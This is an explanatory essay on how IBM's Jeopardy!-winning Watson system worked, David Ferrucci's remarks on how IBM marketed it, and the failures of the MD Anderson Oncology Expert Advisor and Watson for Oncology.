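# David Ferrucci on the Selling of IBM Watson and the Failures of Watson Health

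## What the Jeopardy! system did and what its victory measured

David Ferrucci is a computer scientist who led the IBM Research team behind Watson, which beat two champions of the American television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. IBM then put the Watson name on a wide range of AI products and invested most heavily in health care. That venture ended in cancelled projects and a sale. Ferrucci had already left IBM in 2012 for the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, and in 2015 he founded Elemental Cognition, which combines language models with formal reasoning, according to *Dave Ferrucci, Ph.D*, a biography from IAEAi, the non-profit institute he founded most recently. He has since complained that people talked about Watson as more than it was.

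Part of the trouble is that the name Watson covers two things. The Jeopardy! system is the question-answering machine that Ferrucci's team built between 2007 and 2011, and the Watson brand is the label under which IBM later sold many different products. The quiz was a benchmark for the machine, meaning a fixed task with a known scoring method that researchers use to compare systems or show progress. Deployment, by contrast, means using a system in real work, with real data, users and consequences. How much anyone could learn about deployment from the benchmark depends on what the machine did to win.

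### Where the project came from

Accounts of the project's origin differ. IBM's own history, *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, says Ferrucci pitched the idea to his bosses in 2006, and Axios' *Looking back at Watson's 2011 "Jeopardy!" win* (2021) also traces it to him. Ferrucci gives himself less credit. In NASA's ASK Magazine, Ferrucci (2013) wrote that senior executives had proposed the project around the company for several years and that most people thought it impossible. In a 2024 interview, Life Stories' *David Ferrucci Interview*, he said this happened in 2004 and 2005, after the contestant Ken Jennings had begun a long winning streak, and that he said yes at the end of 2006. A biographical entry from the reference publisher EBSCO names an executive, Charles Lickel, who noticed restaurant diners engrossed in one of Jennings's games. These accounts are broadly consistent if Ferrucci's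 2006 pitch was a plan for carrying out the project, backed by a feasibility study. He told MDNews' *An Exclusive Interview With Dave Ferrucci* (2011) that health care was not the starting point.

The quiz suited Ferrucci because his team already worked on open-domain factoid question answering, which means answering questions about any subject, as long as each has a short factual answer that few people would dispute. But the team's existing system was nowhere near good enough. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that after four weeks of adapting it to Jeopardy!, it got 13% of clues right. Even on the 5% of clues where its confidence was highest, it was right less than half the time.

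### From clue to answer

The replacement was DeepQA, a software design that generates many candidate answers, scores each against evidence and ranks them. Well before any game, the team loaded encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and literary works, then expanded the collection with related passages from the web. The machine had no internet connection during play.

The software first analysed each clue by parsing the grammar, looking for puns and sub-questions, and picking out any word that showed what kind of thing the answer had to be. In a clue about a chess "maneuver", for which the answer was castling, that word was "maneuver". The clues were too varied for even a good set of databases to answer most of them. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 distinct answer types, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample. The system could look up the answer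 in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

Watson searched its stored text with several search engines, which ran different queries in parallel. Other programs then pulled possible answers out of the results, several hundred per clue. The aim at this stage was to miss nothing, since later steps could throw out bad candidates but could not recover a good one the search had missed. A quick filter then cut the list to roughly 100 for closer study.

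The system searched again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the results. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". One retrieved passage stated that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counted shared words rated "Ford" and "Nixon" about equally, because both names were in the same matching sentence. Another program compared the grammatical roles in the clue and the passage, and rated Nixon higher because the clue describes the person who received the pardon. Other programs checked dates or geography. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, date checking eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

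The system then combined all these scores into one ranking. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2019 episode *David Ferrucci*, Ferrucci illustrated the scale with a round-number example of 1,000 candidates with 200 different scores each, which makes 200,000 scores in all. (In practice, the filter let far fewer than 1,000 candidates reach the scorers that needed more computation.) To weight the scores, the team ran the system on past clues with known answers and used machine learning to find the weights that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Models for groups of scores fed into another model, and different classes of clue had different models. Before ranking, the software also merged duplicates such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". The output was an ordered list in which each answer had a confidence score, the system's estimate of the chance that the answer was right. The machine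 buzzed if the top score was high enough.

Ferrucci also recalled that a web search put the answer in the top 10 or 20 documents for only about 65% of clues, so even a system that read those documents perfectly would have fallen short of championship level. The team's own collection, he said, contained the answer for only about 85%. In the 2010 article, however, 85% is the share of clues for which the right answer was among the top 250 candidates, a slightly later step. Ferrucci was probably remembering that figure, since an early test collection had contained the answers to more than 90% of sampled clues. Either way, the system had almost no chance on about one clue in seven, however good its scoring.

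How good was the scoring? Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, tested the full system on 3,508 clues it had never seen, and it got 71.1% right. With all the evidence scorers switched off it got 50.0%. No single scorer was worth as much as one percentage point on its own. Set beside the 85% ceiling, 71.1% means that when the right answer was on the list, the system ranked it first about five times in six. (That is a rough figure, since the two numbers come from different builds.)

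### Why it paid to stay silent

Jeopardy! contestants need not answer every clue, so a player with a score of 71% could beat a champion. The team accounted for this by measuring precision, the share of attempted clues that a player gets right. Accuracy is precision when the player attempts every clue.

A system with 40% accuracy gets 40 of every 100 clues right. If its confidence scores are perfect, those 40 are also the clues it is surest about. When it attempts only its 50 surest clues, it gets 40 right, and its precision is 80%. If its confidence scores are worthless, the 50 it attempts are no better than a random half, so it gets 20 right and its precision stays at 40%. The answers are the same in both cases, so the difference in precision comes only from how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

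The rules of the game make this valuable. A right response earns the clue's dollar value *v* and a wrong one loses the same amount. If *p* is the chance of being right, an attempt is worth *pv* − (1 − *p*)*v*, or (2*p* − 1)*v*, on average. That is positive only when *p* is above one half. (The actual threshold moved with the state of the game, and a player with little to lose could buzz on less.)

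Ferrucci and colleagues give these figures for people and machines:

| Player | Clues attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's earlier system, every clue | 100% | 13% |
| Typical winning contestant | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, average over his 2004 streak | 62% | 92% |
| Jeopardy! system, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Jeopardy! system, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |

At 85% precision on 70 clues out of 100, the system would average 59.5 right and 10.5 wrong, a net of 49. Attempting all 100 at 71.1% accuracy would net only about 42. Skipping the 30 clues it was least confident about therefore gave a better net result than answering everything, though these figures, too, come from different builds.

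Jennings's 62% in the table understates how many answers he knew, because a contestant gets credit for a clue only after beating two rivals to the buzzer. The machine's 70% comes from tests with no rivals. The table therefore shows that the system had reached the range where champions play, but not that it knew more than Jennings.

### Two decisions that shaped the machine

Ferrucci had committed to finishing in three to five years, and he thought real language understanding was not achievable in that time. He said in 2019 that he had decided from the start that "we're not going to actually understand language to solve this problem." He used "understanding" to mean interpreting a question in terms of how people think about the world (what motivates them, what causes what) and then reasoning to an answer. The Jeopardy! system instead parsed sentences, matched them against other sentences and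 weighed the matches. Ferrucci also turned away researchers who wanted to model how humans answer questions.

Ferrucci was recalling this eight years after the match, and writing from the time uses the word "understand" more loosely. In the 2010 article, the first step "attempts to understand what the question is asking". Such wording could easily give a reader a grander idea of the machine than its builders had. But the procedures in the same article support his account. The answer type, for example, is just a word taken from the clue, and the system can use it without knowing what it means.

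The other decision was to judge each component by its effect on the system's final score on Jeopardy! clues. A researcher might come to Ferrucci with a parser that did 2% better on the usual test for parsers. He would ask what it did for the final score, and as he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, without an estimate and experiments to back it up, "it doesn't get in." Brown and colleagues confirm the rule, "with a few exceptions". They also describe a clue about the novel *Ivanhoe* that contained both "his" and "her", where the software could not tell which pronoun stood for the answer. This looks like a basic failure of reading, but the rule led the team to drop the problem after they counted such clues and found them extremely rare.

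This was an excellent way to run a research project, and it is hard to believe that the team would have finished in four years without it. It also meant that the team judged what was worth building by the quiz. Brown and colleagues note, for example, that a contestant offers only one answer, so it hardly matters on the show whether the right one ranks second or fiftieth. The ranking matters a great deal to a professional who wants a short list with supporting evidence.

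The team preferred general methods to narrow fixes, and in 2008 it tried DeepQA on questions from TREC, a research competition in text retrieval. Accuracy was about 35% at first, and rose above 60% after a few weeks of adding components made for TREC and retraining the ranking on TREC questions. In a repeat in 2010, accuracy rose from 51% to 67%. The design could therefore be adapted beyond Jeopardy!, but it needed new components and new training data, and the TREC questions were also factoid questions with known answers.

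### What the match tested

IBM staged the contest at its research laboratory in Yorktown, New York, in January 2011, and it aired in February. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the other champion. Its best-known mistake came in a final round, where contestants cannot pass. Asked for a US city, it gave the absurd answer "Toronto", but added five question marks to show that its confidence was low, as it should have been.

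The match was a weak measure of the system's ability. Ferrucci put the chance of losing at 25 to 30%, and he would have learned little about the technology from a loss, because a lucky wager can change the result of a game. His team had already written in 2010 that a handful of games is not statistically meaningful. Their private tests on thousands of unseen clues were better evidence. IBM and the producers also agreed to exclude some of the show's usual clues, including those with pictures or sound and those that needed special spoken instructions.

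*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a slide deck with the same title as the article, lists five things the quiz measured: breadth of subject, complex language, precision, accurate confidence and speed. This was a real achievement, since no earlier system had combined them at that level. The deck carries a 2010 copyright line but treats the win as past. Its final slide, headed "Taking Watson beyond Jeopardy!", amounts to Ferrucci's own list of what the quiz had not tested.

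A Jeopardy! clue is a single, carefully edited sentence that contains what a player needs. The system outlined on the slide would instead work from long, incomplete descriptions of a problem, such as an entire medical record. It would hold a dialogue and ask follow-up questions, whereas an exchange on the show ends after one answer. It would also give evidence for its answers, since a useful adviser has to give reasons and a contestant never does.

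The last item is continuous learning. The Jeopardy! system learned in batches from a stock of old clues, but even the quiz changed over time. When one of the scientists sorted the test clues by date, the team found that the machine did worse on those written after 2002, when the show's writers had begun to make them more playful. The team could see that drop and work on it because each clue came with an official answer.

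## What Ferrucci said about the machine and the brand

The day after Watson's victory, IBM said in an advertisement that it was already exploring ways to apply "Watson skills" to health care, finance, law and academia. Steve Lohr quotes the advertisement in his New York Times article *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), which also contains Ferrucci's best-known comment on how IBM sold the machine. The scientists had named their computer DeepJ!, after IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, but marketers renamed it for the company's founder, Thomas Watson Sr. After the victory, customers wanted their own Watson, but IBM, in Lohr's words, "had little to sell".

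### One name, many products

The first plans for Watson in medicine more or less added speech recognition and a medical library to the Jeopardy! system. Within days of the broadcast, IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance announced a medical assistant that could be ready in as little as 18 months, according to Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson*. A doctor would ask a question aloud, and the software would search reference works, past cases and journals for an answer, perhaps with a confidence score.

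Three years later, IBM still had few Watson products. In January 2014 it set up the Watson Group, a business unit of about 2,000 people, and committed more than $1 billion to it. The unit included the team that first worked on Watson, according to DBTA's *IBM Watson Goes to Work in NYC's Silicon Alley*, though Ferrucci had left by then. In *IBM Carves Out Watson Business Headquartered In The Big Apple*, Morgan (2014) wrote that it had taken two years to get Watson to do "very specific" and limited medical tasks. Morgan also cited a Wall Street Journal report about a transcript of IBM executives discussing the business. They wanted $1 billion in revenue by 2018, and total sales so far were under $100 million.

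IBM's language at the launch was much grander than its sales. *IBM expects its new Watson Group to deliver profound cognitive innovations*, in Intelligence Community News, reported IBM's promise of "software, services and apps that think". Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, told the audience that Watson was not a super search engine, because it "understands the haystack" in which it finds the needle. Michael Rhodin, the head of the new group, said in The Verge's report on the launch that Watson had learned to retrieve everything relevant to a cancer patient's decision, including "all the medical information that exists in the world". Ferrucci's team, however, had built the quiz machine without trying to make it understand language.

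The Watson name spread quickly in 2015. IBM bought AlchemyAPI and then launched Watson-branded programming interfaces, which are services that other companies' software can call on (Datanami, 2019). In September, Fortune (2015) reported on a new Watson health business in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and remarked that if you asked IBM about almost anything, "Watson will be the answer". In October, Fortune reported on "yet another business unit centered on Watson", a consulting arm. In IBM's television advertisements, Watson was a single disembodied voice that chatted with Serena Williams and Bob Dylan.

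David Kenny, who ran the Watson business, was more candid about this than IBM was in its advertisements. "Right now there isn't a single Watson," he told Leaf (2016) in *IBM Watson*. IBM had one Watson for oncology and others for radiology, law, tax and customer service, as well as more than three dozen programming interfaces. Kenny argued that a system does better when experts train it on one subject. This was a sensible way to build products, and it fits what Ferrucci's team experienced when it adapted DeepQA to the TREC questions.

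Some early products did descend from the Jeopardy! system. A chapter of an IBM book, O'Reilly's *Evolution from DeepQA to Watson Developer Cloud*, traces the development from DeepQA through Watson Engagement Advisor and Watson Oncology Advisor to the later cloud services. IBM also offered developers a question-answering service, which was probably the closest they could get to the machine on television. IBM withdrew it at the end of 2015 and split its components into separate services because not every application needed all of them, as Simon O'Doherty explained in reply to ImGenie's forum question, *How to use QA service of IBM Watson with REST API*.

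Knight (2016) wrote in *IBM's Watson Is Everywhere*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that "very little of the technology used to win Jeopardy! remains in Watson." Lohr describes natural language processing as a core capability of the 2021 products and the same ability that helped win the quiz, which suggests a closer link between those products and the original machine. Both accounts can be right, because natural language processing is a whole field, and two programs can belong to it without sharing any code.

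In 2021, Watson was a set of software tools that companies used to automate routine work in areas such as accounting, payments and customer service. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence compared them for the Times with similar tools from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on standard language tasks, such as picking out the people and places in a sentence. Watson did as well as the others and sometimes better. IBM reported 40,000 Watson customers and now offered, in a television advertisement, to help companies "automate the little things".

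Companies often put one name on many products. But most people had heard of Watson because of the Jeopardy! match, and by 2016 it was evidence about very few of the products IBM sold under that name.

### What Ferrucci hoped for while at IBM

Ferrucci promoted Watson in 2011 and 2012. His *Building Watson* slide deck lists relevance to IBM's customers as an aim and names eight possible areas of use, including health care. That is twice as many as IBM named in its advertisement. While still at IBM, he told Live Science that the *Jeopardy* win had only "scratched the surface" of the project's potential. The profile, *Jeopardy Champ Watson's Creator Discusses Being a Scientist*, then mentions help with diagnosis. In 2024 he recalled to Life Stories that he had travelled the world giving pitches about Watson during IBM's centennial in 2011.

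He worked on the first applications too. The biography that accompanies Danaylov (2019), in *Former IBM Watson Team Leader David Ferrucci on AI and Elemental Cognition*, credits him with pioneering Watson's applications in 2011 and 2012 and so helping to lay the technical foundation for IBM's Watson division. A biography from the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering describes a method called Adapt Watson, developed under his leadership, as the foundation of that division. (People usually supply or approve biographies of this kind, so Ferrucci was probably happy to take the credit.)

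Ferrucci gave his fullest account of what he wanted to build in *Building the Watson Team*, published in the Spring 2012 issue of NASA's ASK Magazine while he was still at IBM. His team was working on a machine for medical diagnosis and treatment evaluation that would explain its recommendations. "Unlike Watson on Jeopardy!", he wrote, this system would be interactive. It might offer a doctor five possible answers, with the evidence sorted by symptoms, drug interactions, patient history and demographics, and then ask the doctor to confirm a fact that would raise its confidence in the top answer. It would also show the most relevant documents so that the doctor could judge their reliability and make the decision.

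A research system called WatsonPaths was a step in this direction. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017), which Ferrucci co-authored, describes software that builds on the Jeopardy! system but takes questions that are not factoids. The question might be a patient summary followed by a request for the most likely diagnosis, and the software breaks the summary into individual pieces of information before it tries to answer. Ferrucci saw this as the direction AI research needed to take. By January 2014 WatsonPaths was also a selling point, and Rhodin was telling reporters that it "enables the system to reason".

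### Why he left

Ferrucci moved to Bridgewater at the end of 2012. The following May he explained the move to Lohr for a New York Times blog post, *David Ferrucci: Life After Watson*. He came close to blaming IBM's direction when he said that people tied him so closely to Watson's win, and to "where I.B.M. was taking it", that he had almost begun to lose his identity.

This could be a polite complaint about the marketing or, equally, the discomfort of someone everybody knew for one thing. In the same interview he said he had had "a great, great career" at IBM. He was attracted by a smaller organisation and a field new to him, and he thought Bridgewater was modelling the economy in much the way WatsonPaths approached medicine. In 2024 he told Life Stories that he had also wanted to pursue his own idea of AI systems that keep language, logic and data separate.

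In the ASK article, Ferrucci described working hard to keep his team at IBM together after the match "in the face of pressure to chop it up". But that was a dispute about staffing. He does not say in any of these accounts that he left because of how IBM sold Watson, and the 2013 remark is too ambiguous to show whether he did.

### Kind words, 2018 and 2019

Ferrucci was generous to IBM in his interview for *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford's 2018 book of conversations with AI researchers. He said Watson's success had allowed IBM "to transform itself into an AI company". He added that the project had taught him that purely statistical methods were limited when it came to "understanding", by which he meant here the ability to give people explanations they can use.

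Ford then asked him about IBM's mixed results in commercialising Watson. Ferrucci answered that he was "many miles away" from it and that success was hard to measure. He thought IBM had "seized Watson as a brand" to get into the AI business, and that the brand had given it the opportunity. He said IBM's AI work had been scattered across the company before the match, and the excitement helped to bring it together under one name. His answer was mostly favourable, though "seized" may sound like an accusation on its own. He did not mention that he had warned IBM, although Ford's question gave him an obvious chance to do so.

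In May 2019, Ferrucci asked whether people were being honest about how difficult AI is, speaking about AI in general on TWIML AI's *Are We Being Honest About How Difficult AI Really Is?* (2019). Later that year, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the Jeopardy! project had been a success because its goal was to build the most advanced open-domain question-answering system. It was "not a success in natural language understanding", he said, "but that was not the goal".

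He also told Fridman that talking to Ken Jennings had surprised him, because it led him to think that the machine might answer clues much as a human champion does. Both would pick out a few cues, run quickly through what they have stored and score the possibilities without much reasoning. This may help explain why the win impressed people so much. Viewers can reasonably assume that a person who wins at Jeopardy! can also follow an argument or read a contract, since people who know that much generally can. But the game tests neither ability, and nobody had grounds to assume that the machine had them.

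### "It wasn't the marketing message"

The claim that Ferrucci warned IBM comes from Lohr's July 2021 article. Lohr wrote that Ferrucci told business colleagues his team had built Watson to identify word patterns and predict correct answers for a trivia game. He said it was not an all-purpose answer box ready for commercial use and might well fail a second-grade reading comprehension test. Ferrucci recalled that this "wasn't the marketing message," and his colleagues listened politely but did little more.

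Only those five words are in quotation marks. The rest is Lohr's paraphrase of a warning from about ten years earlier, and he cites no memo or named colleague to confirm it. The substance is easy to believe because it matches how the team built the machine. I would be wary of basing an argument on the details, and the second-grade test is the one most likely to have come later. By 2021 Ferrucci had spent six years at Elemental Cognition, which tested software on very simple stories. He had also told Ford that his daughter, at seven, found she could answer a school question about electricity by matching words in the text, and complained that she didn't understand what electricity was. He may have had the same comparison in mind in 2011 or thought of it afterwards.

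Martin Kohn, once chief medical scientist at IBM Research, described a similar reception. He told Lohr that he had recommended using Watson for narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, instead of for cancer treatment. "I was told I didn't understand," Kohn said. His advice was about which product to build, so his account does not confirm what Ferrucci said, but it makes it more plausible that executives heard cautious advice from their scientists and carried on.

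### Later remarks, 2023 and 2024

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype, interviewed Ferrucci for two podcast episodes about Watson. In the first, Aventine's *And the winner is…Watson!* (2023), Ferrucci said that people who expect a search engine to find something related and interesting are nearly always happy with it. But once you tell them that a question-answering system will give them accurate answers, he said, "the expectations go through the roof almost immediately". He was explaining why *Jeopardy!* was so hard, but IBM's salespeople later created the same expectations in hospitals.

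The second episode, Aventine's *How IBM's Big Bet Failed*, is about Watson and cancer. Ferrucci speaks in it only about how people make decisions, using a story about his father's medical emergency. Marcus reports that Ferrucci shared his view that a system could be great at Jeopardy! and still not work for cancer.

The episode also covers IBM's first meeting with Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre, which Ferrucci attended with Rometty. Ari Caroline, who worked at the hospital, recalls that the person leading the discussion described something he "clearly didn't really understand himself". Marcus, as narrator, adds that Ferrucci was there but "strangely silent", and that he left IBM before long. Marcus gives no source for the silence, and Caroline does not mention it in the episode, although he may have done so off the recording. Even if Ferrucci did say nothing, that would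 not show he was holding back objections, since people stay quiet in meetings with their chief executive for many reasons.

Ferrucci was bluntest in the Life Stories interview of April 2024. "Watson was hyped a lot," he said, and people had talked about it as "something more than it was". He did not say who had hyped it. He then said that it was the most advanced system of its kind at the time and could have helped a lot with search and knowledge management. Rometty had rejected almost the same comparison when she told the 2014 audience that Watson was no super search engine.

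### Whether the warning fits the hopes

The private warning about the machine that existed at the time is mostly compatible with the public hopes, which were for a machine Ferrucci's team had yet to build. He distinguishes the two in the ASK article, where he calls Jeopardy! "only a step on the road" and says there is still a lot of work to do.

Someone reading Live Science would have had a harder time telling the machine from the brand. When the inventor of a famous machine says its greatest triumph only scratched the surface, most people conclude the machine can already do much more. If Ferrucci was telling colleagues at the time that it might fail a child's reading test, he was evidently not telling the public. That is normal for an employee, but it means he helped raise the expectations he was warning about.

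Ferrucci was not always cautious after he left, either. In the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* he predicted that within three to five years a computer could learn to understand in something like the way a human mind does. When Ford pressed him, he called this "a very aggressive timeline" and said he was probably wrong.

### IBM's answer

IBM accepts that things went wrong. It told Lohr that Watson had been a learning journey, and that any attempt to commercialise pioneering technology involves wrong turns and setbacks. "Innovation is always a process," said Rob Thomas, who had run the Watson business for the previous few years. He divided Watson's history into the technical achievement of the quiz, some years of "experimentation" with big services contracts, and a shift to selling products. Manoj Saxena, a former general manager of the business, told Lohr that the challenges had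 turned out "far more difficult and time-consuming than anticipated". Thomas had been more positive two years earlier on IBM's own blog, where he wrote in *IBM Watson* (2019) that early success with clients had created excitement, which led to more opportunity.

The defence is partly reasonable. Nobody could have known in 2011 exactly which uses would work, and Ferrucci himself had persuaded his researchers to take on the quiz by arguing that even a failure would teach them something. But IBM could have told its customers that it was experimenting. Instead, Rometty and Rhodin told them in 2014 that Watson understood the haystack and could retrieve all the medical information in the world.

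## What happened at MD Anderson and in Watson Health

IBM signed its two main cancer agreements in 2012, with Memorial Sloan Kettering in March and with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston in June. Ferrucci left IBM at the end of that year, before either project had produced a finished product and more than two years before IBM created Watson Health.

### The Oncology Expert Advisor

The MD Anderson project aimed to give cancer doctors in community practices the kind of advice a specialist in Houston could give. The Oncology Expert Advisor would read a patient's records, summarise the history, and suggest suitable approved treatments and clinical trials. It searched more than 23 million abstracts in Medline, a database of medical research, for supporting evidence. Lynda Chin, who chaired MD Anderson's department of genomic medicine, conceived the project and led it until she left in April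 2015. She is married to Ronald DePinho, who was the hospital's president at the time.

The hospital paid for everything. Companies usually pay research centres to work on their products, according to a Forbes report quoted in Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*, but MD Anderson would apparently have owned the result. Dinsmore's scathing post-mortem, *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, quotes a contract term that would also have given IBM about a third of the value the hospital derived from a fully operational system, with a minimum of $450,000 a month.

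The project began with myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of bone marrow disorders that can turn into leukaemia, then expanded to five more types of leukaemia and later lung cancer. The trade magazine CIO reports that the hospital and IBM extended their contract 12 times. The original plan included pilots at two other hospitals, but these never happened. Chin told auditors that outside partners had shown "a lack of engagement or interest", and that security and compliance reviews of the cloud data store had taken a long time.

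At MD Anderson, the tool reached pilots for leukaemia and lung cancer, and some doctors liked it. Koichi Takahashi, a leukaemia specialist there, told the Washington Post in June 2015 that its ability to put together a patient's history was "amazing" and said, "He beats me." *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* sets this praise beside an official description of the system from 15 months later. By then no doctor was using it in the clinic. IBM had ended support for the pilot and demonstration versions on September 1, 2016, and the IBM agreement in force described the system as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

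### What the auditors found, and what they left alone

That description comes from an audit by the University of Texas System, which MD Anderson belongs to. The university posted the audit on January 31, 2017, and most of the press coverage followed in February. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* reports that the hospital had spent $62.1 million, about $39 million of it on IBM. MD Anderson also hired the consulting firm PwC to write a business plan, and paid it $21.2 million according to Forbes or nearly $23 million according to Ars Technica. Only the higher figure brings the two firms' payments up to the total.

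The auditors reviewed six purchases worth $51.4 million that MD Anderson had made without competition. Two lacked the required formal justification, and someone without authority had signed a change to a contract. Some fees were just below the amount that required approval from the university's governing board. The hospital had also spent donations before receiving them, which left the project with an $11.59 million deficit.

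Chin had not put the project through the hospital's IT approval process, on the grounds that it was research. The auditors accepted that the rules were ambiguous but concluded that the IT department should have overseen the work. In Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, Chin replied that senior IT managers could have objected at the weekly project meetings, which they attended. She called the unauthorised signature "genuinely a mistake".

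The most damaging finding was that MD Anderson paid invoices whether or not the contractors had delivered what they promised. Chin called this inaccurate, saying that the contractors did deliver but the work no longer matched contracts written 18 months earlier. William McRaven, the university's chancellor, wrote that shifting research goals had made the original terms moot, but that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised ones. The audit therefore shows that MD Anderson could not prove it got what it paid for. That is a serious failing in a public hospital, but it does not establish that the contractors failed to do the work.

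The audit is even less useful for judging the software. The auditors wrote that it "should not be interpreted as an opinion on the scientific basis" or the capabilities of the system, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. IBM likewise said, in a statement printed in Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017), that the report had assessed "procurement practices, not the value or functionality" of the tool. Yet IBM went on to cite the same report as the source for Watson's 90% accuracy in lung cancer.

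The auditors were repeating what oncology staff had told them about an internal pilot, and had not tested anything themselves. The staff had also said that the system needed significant updating before further testing. An IBM spokesperson described the 90% as how often the tool agreed with experts, and told Forbes that it "likely could have been deployed" if MD Anderson had wanted to go ahead. That claim is hard to reconcile with the agreement that called the tool not ready for clinical use, unless the spokesperson meant after much more work.

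MD Anderson said it had put the project on hold and was inviting bids "to see where the industry has progressed". DePinho told staff that the pause would allow a more mature plan for selling the system. Chin insisted it was "a success technically".

### Old records and doctors' notes

In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its electronic record system, ClinicStation, with one from Epic. Both pilots had run on ClinicStation, and nobody adapted the Oncology Expert Advisor to Epic, so it could no longer take in current patient data. Its information on drugs and open clinical trials was also out of date, and the oncology staff said both problems needed fixing before tests could resume. The switch would have cut off any software configured for the old records, so the loss of patient data is weak evidence about Watson's quality.

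Doctors' notes posed a more fundamental problem. Medical records are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes, and every doctor writes differently. "Teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought," Chin told the medical news outlet STAT for its September 2017 investigation, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

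The best technical evidence is a peer-reviewed paper in The Oncologist, *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care* (2019), which tested the system on the records of past patients. The researchers established correct answers for about 1,000 of them. They measured how well the system read the records using the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of the system's findings that are right and recall (*R*) is the share of the right findings that it makes.

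| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Extracting facts that do not depend on time, such as the diagnosis | F1 of 90–96% |
| Extracting facts that depend on time, such as the order of past treatments | F1 of 63–65% |
| Suggesting approved treatments | Recall 99.9%, precision 88% |
| Finding suitable clinical trials | Recall 97.9%, precision 96.9% |

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 64% means the system misses about a third of the facts and about a third of what it reports is wrong. That is a serious weakness, because a doctor choosing the next treatment has to know what the patient has already had and when. The treatment suggestions scored far better, but they started from a patient profile the system had already put together, so those scores may not reflect the full effect of a faulty timeline.

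The paper partly supports Chin's claim of technical success. The system could do much of what its designers wanted when it was run on old records, but nobody tested whether doctors who used it treated their patients better.

Chin also told STAT about an obstacle she considered a showstopper. She had hoped to find patterns in how particular groups of patients respond to treatment, but one hospital does not see enough patients for that. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer is "still not a very big number", she said, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more.

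### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, the product IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, did go into clinical use. By September 2017 more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it, nearly all of them outside the United States. The hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

Hospital staff entered the patient's details and clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The software then listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (worth considering) and red (not recommended). Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had decided each treatment's colour. STAT's reporters watched three of them work on bladder cancer with five IBM engineers. There was little research on patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but the doctors chose anyway because the software required an answer.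 "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, one of the doctors.

The system also searched the medical literature, but only for studies to show alongside a recommendation that came from the training. In the Jeopardy! system, the evidence determined the ranking of answers. Watson for Oncology could therefore show a study that didn't support its recommendation. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, described asking about patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson sometimes recommended a type of drug that he normally gave only to patients whose cancer had spread there, and cited a study of such patients in support.

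Nor did the software learn from what happened to patients. It learned what Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred, and they were open about it. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called it "a very unapologetic bias", grounded in vast experience. This is a perfectly respectable product: expert advice from a famous hospital, available anywhere. But some customers thought they were buying something else. A medical director at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida said he told patients that it was "a worldwide consultation". Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, told STAT that "the sheer amount of data" removed any bias. (IBM later said that she had meant Watson in general.)

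Expert preferences also go out of date. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, recalled a conference presentation that changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week. The doctors and engineers then had to add new literature and cases to the system by hand.

### The internal documents

In July 2018 STAT published a second and more serious report, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*. The documents were slides that Andrew Norden, then Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented to colleagues in the summer of 2017. According to the slides, the system's poor advice was largely due to its training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained it on "synthetic" cases, meaning patients they had made up. The number of cases, which IBM had chosen "without statistical input",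 ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer.

Norden's example of unsafe advice was a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding and carries a warning against use in patients who are bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the case came from system testing and did not involve a real patient. The documents do not mention harm to anyone. The error still matters because any oncologist should catch it, but the hospitals that relied on Watson most had few oncologists.

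Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases. It said that its doctors had used historical patients in 2014, but that IBM found synthetic ones more suitable because old cases reflect old standards of care and a narrower choice of treatments. This defense has some merit, since a well-made hypothetical may be better than a real patient from five years ago if the aim is to copy what experts would do today. STAT's first report had also mentioned plans to add real cases to the bladder cancer training.

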